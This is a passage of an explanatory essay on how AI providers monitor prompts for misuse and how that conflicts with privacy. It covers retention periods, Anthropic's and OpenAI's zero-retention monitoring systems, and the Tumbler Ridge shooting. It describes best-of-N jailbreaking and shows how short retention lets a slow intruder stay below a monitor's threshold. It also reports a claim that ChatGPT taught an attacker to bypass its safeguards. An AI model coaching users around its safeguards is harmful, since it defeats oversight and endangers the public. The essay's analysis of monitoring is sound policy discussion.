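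The First Circuit read *Carpenter* narrowly and reasoned that patients should expect less privacy in records of controlled drugs because the government has long regulated and inspected those records. This describes the law fairly, but it is uncomfortable as a general principle because the government could reduce people's right to privacy by monitoring them for long enough.

State law still matters when local police want the records. In 2013, when Utah did not require a warrant, a detective there investigating drugs missing from ambulances searched the prescription records of 480 fire department employees. Two of them sued, but in *Pyle v. Woods* (2017) an appeals court ruled that the detective was immune because no earlier decision had clearly forbidden such a search. By then, Utah had begun requiring a warrant. Many other states let police request a person's records for an active investigation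 without a warrant.

States can also change what a database contains. In October 2024, Louisiana classified mifepristone and misoprostol, which doctors use for abortions and miscarriages, as controlled substances. This brought both drugs under the state's prescription monitoring. A system built to detect opioid misuse can therefore end up holding records of politically contested care.

### Why providers want to store prompts

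AI providers want to keep prompts because some misuse, like the slow break-in described earlier, is visible only across several conversations. Anthropic gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work.

How long a provider stores prompts limits what a monitor can find. In the earlier example of weak evidence adding up, 60 requests raised the probability that a customer was an intruder from 0.1% to 98%. Suppose the intruder sends one request every two days, so the series takes 120 days. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days has only about 15 of the requests at any time, and these raise the probability to 1.5%. If the provider stores nothing and judges each request alone, the probability reaches only 0.12%.

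### The dispute over 30-day storage

From June 9, 2026, businesses that wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept 30-day storage of their prompts and answers, even if they had a zero data retention agreement for other models. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. By default, no employee could read the stored data. If the automated systems flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty required keeping it longer.

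Many businesses objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to store personal data for a limited time if they have a legal basis for it, so Willing's claim that storing the data would violate the GDPR is too broad. But even when storage is lawful, a company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to tell all its customers and update its contracts.

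Anthropic had said in a risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but was essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI announced in August that it would continue to offer zero data retention, using a new monitoring system. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the data themselves.

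OpenAI's announcement may have affected the timing, but it probably wasn't the original reason for the change. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes working on the design with more than 100 customers, which must have taken longer than two weeks.

EFS wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it, so the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime. For those customers, Anthropic gave up the stored history it had called essential weeks earlier. They may have been unlikely to misuse the models, but an intruder using a key stolen from one of them would have left no stored history either.

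### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS entered public beta in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the customer keeps its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.

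If the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team retrieves the case, looks up the original conversations in its own storage and decides what to do. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring.

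Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and review without Anthropic's staff are separate settings, so a company that turns on only the first may still allow human review by Anthropic. The customer also pays for the storage and loses some features. For example, Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that customers using EFS can't submit new batch jobs, which process many requests together.

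Even the older form of zero data retention had exceptions. In the November 10 version of *API and data retention*, Anthropic reserved the right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, so it could have a record of a customer's suspected violations even after deleting every prompt.

EFS gives the customer more control but also more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must provide the staff to handle the alerts. A large bank already has a security team that can do this, but a small firm may not.

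The arrangement works best when the misuser is an employee or a thief whom the company wants to stop, and much less well when the company itself is the misuser. The biology platform described earlier reached Claude through another company's service with zero data retention. Under EFS, the company running that service would receive the alerts, so the outcome would depend on whether it was willing to investigate a paying customer. Anthropic would need a way to detect a business that ignored its alerts, much as the DEA had to detect Masters' failure to report suspicious orders.

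### How OpenAI's system compares

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, resembles EFS but gives the provider more information. When it detects a risk, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can use that to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that customers can share their conversations with OpenAI to appeal or to explain legitimate work. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* gives September 22 as the start of the rollout.

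OpenAI stores ordinary API customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse. It can approve customers for zero data retention, but reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models. The table compares the main arrangements for business customers.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations stay | Who at the AI provider may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 30-day storage | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
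| Anthropic: EFS with all three options | In the customer's cloud storage | Nobody |
| OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Nobody, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | Encrypted, with OpenAI | Nobody, unless the law requires it; the same image exception applies |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if flagged | Human reviewers |

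OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse, but it must first notify the customer in writing. This lets OpenAI gather evidence if alerts alone aren't enough. However, a dishonest customer who receives the notice can stop the misuse before OpenAI has stored anything useful.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says Anthropic and OpenAI originally disagreed about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved much closer to OpenAI's position.

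Neither company offers these systems to consumers. A bank can keep its conversations in its own storage, but a person who tells a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage has to rely on the provider's rules and the law.

### What governments ask for

In one respect, US law protects those conversations better than it protects prescriptions. Anthropic says that a government may need a search warrant to get prompts and answers, though a subpoena can be enough for a name or email address. The DEA can use a subpoena to find out which controlled drugs a patient takes. *Carpenter* could support even stronger protection for AI conversations, which may reveal more than a person's movements. But using a chatbot is more voluntary than carrying a phone, and people type their prompts deliberately, so a court might not extend the decision that far.

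Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025 show few government requests.

| Type of request | Requests | Accounts | Requests for which Anthropic provided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Names, email addresses and other account details | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Emergency disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preservation of data | 7 | 29 | Not applicable |

A preservation request requires the provider to keep data while investigators seek legal authority to obtain it. Anthropic normally tells users when a government asks for their data, unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. The table excludes US national security requests, which Anthropic reports separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for all of 2024.

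During the same six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, so nearly all of its enforcement happened without a government request. The table also excludes information that Anthropic volunteered to the authorities, as it did with the biology platform, so a user's data can reach the police without appearing in these figures. The company's threshold for reporting people therefore matters as much as its response to warrants.

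### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after detecting conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: the attacker's mother and half-brother, five students and an education assistant. The attack injured another 27 people, and the attacker also died. The attacker was 18, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

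OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal threshold for contacting the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April for not contacting them. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) notes in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that an apology is not an admission of legal liability.

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April, and students and school staff filed another 30 in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that executives chose only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that the executives named were involved. The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it reinforced the user's violent thoughts. In September, a journalist reported that the chatbot had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report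 raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

British Columbia and the local school board filed a separate lawsuit against OpenAI on September 21. The province wants compensation for public costs and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence. No court has ever held that an AI company had a duty to warn the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Nobody has yet proved in court how specific the conversations were, who decided not to report them, or whether the police could have prevented the attack.

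### Should providers report more users to the police?

The case for a lower threshold is that banning an account doesn't stop a planned attack. The police may also have information the provider lacks, such as earlier threats or a gun in the house. A conversation that looks ambiguous to OpenAI could be alarming to an officer who has already visited the family.

The main argument against it is that violent talk is common and attacks are rare. Suppose a provider's staff review 100,000 accounts with violent conversations in a year, and 10 of them belong to people who will attack someone.

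| Threshold | People reported | Future attackers among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Low | 5,000 | 7 | 0.14% |

The lower threshold identifies four more attackers but produces 4,800 more reports, or 1,200 for each additional attacker. If the police could stop half of those four attacks, that would be 2,400 reports for each attack prevented. These figures are invented, but they show why hindsight is a poor guide. After an attack, everyone can see the attacker's account, but not the thousands of similar accounts whose users never hurt anybody.

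Whether 2,400 reports is too many depends largely on what the police do with them. Checking a name against earlier complaints and gun records might take a few minutes. Sending armed officers to 2,400 homes would frighten many innocent people and could get some of them killed. A lower threshold is therefore easier to defend if most reports lead only to police checking their records.

Frequent reporting could also keep people from seeking help. Someone with violent thoughts may tell a chatbot what he would not tell his family, and a good answer could persuade him to see a doctor. If he expects the chatbot to report him, he may say nothing. The patients in *Whalen* described a similar fear, and this one is just as hard to measure.

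Companies face legal risks whether or not they report a threat. 정 points out that a Korean provider could be accused of negligence if it stayed silent, and of breaking privacy law if it reported a threat that wasn't urgent enough. Monitoring may also increase a company's liability, because a provider that has seen a threat is easier to blame than one that never looked. A strict duty to report could therefore encourage companies to monitor less carefully. A law could counter this by requiring a reasonable level of monitoring and protecting companies that report carefully and in good faith.

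정 recommends that companies settle in advance who makes the decision and how to judge whether a threat is specific, names a target and is imminent. They should also record their reasons in a form nobody can change later. This wouldn't guarantee the right decision, but it would let a court see what the company knew at the time.

### What each privacy safeguard fails to protect

A provider can reduce the need for stored prompts by keeping a summary instead. With the patient intruder, it could update a single risk score after each request, delete the text and still end up at 98%. As Gogia points out, a system has to keep some information to detect behavior over time, but it doesn't have to keep the conversation itself.

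A score can't be checked or corrected once the text behind it is deleted. Suppose a customer asks on Monday how to change a server's settings, and on Friday it becomes clear that the server belongs to someone else. A monitor with only Monday's score could not reconsider the request. Deleting the text could also hurt an honest administrator, because no reviewer could see that all 60 requests concerned one authorized project. A written summary would preserve more context, but it could reveal a patient's diagnosis or a company's plans.

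Access logs, such as the one Anthropic keeps for its reviewers, help catch people who read conversations without a good reason, but only if somebody checks the logs. They don't prevent the reading. The user would be most motivated to check, but Anthropic offers access logs only to eligible organizations. A reviewer with a valid reason to open a conversation will also see anything else the user wrote in it.

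Keeping records only briefly limits how much a thief or investigator can obtain at once, but it also helps someone who misuses an account slowly. It can't protect data that the provider is ordered to keep. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. Most of those users had nothing to do with the dispute. A preservation request from the police can also stop the deletion of a suspect's data.

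Customer-held keys prevent the provider's staff from opening stored conversations, but the provider's software still has to scan the text for misuse. The customer must therefore trust that the software sends out only the alert. The keys also don't protect employees from their employer, which can read everything they typed. A court can order the customer to hand over the conversations, even if the AI provider has no copy.

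Technical methods can reduce the need for trust. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses two of them. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed part of a computer that the operator can't look into. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Together they could show a customer that only the approved monitoring software has access to the customer's conversations.

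Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including software updates, incidents and appeals. Providers need to update their monitors as misusers change their methods, and customers have to verify the new program after each update. Verification shows only that the program is the approved one, not that its judgments are right. If the program wrongly flags a security tester, she may have to give the provider the conversations that the system was supposed to keep private in order to appeal.
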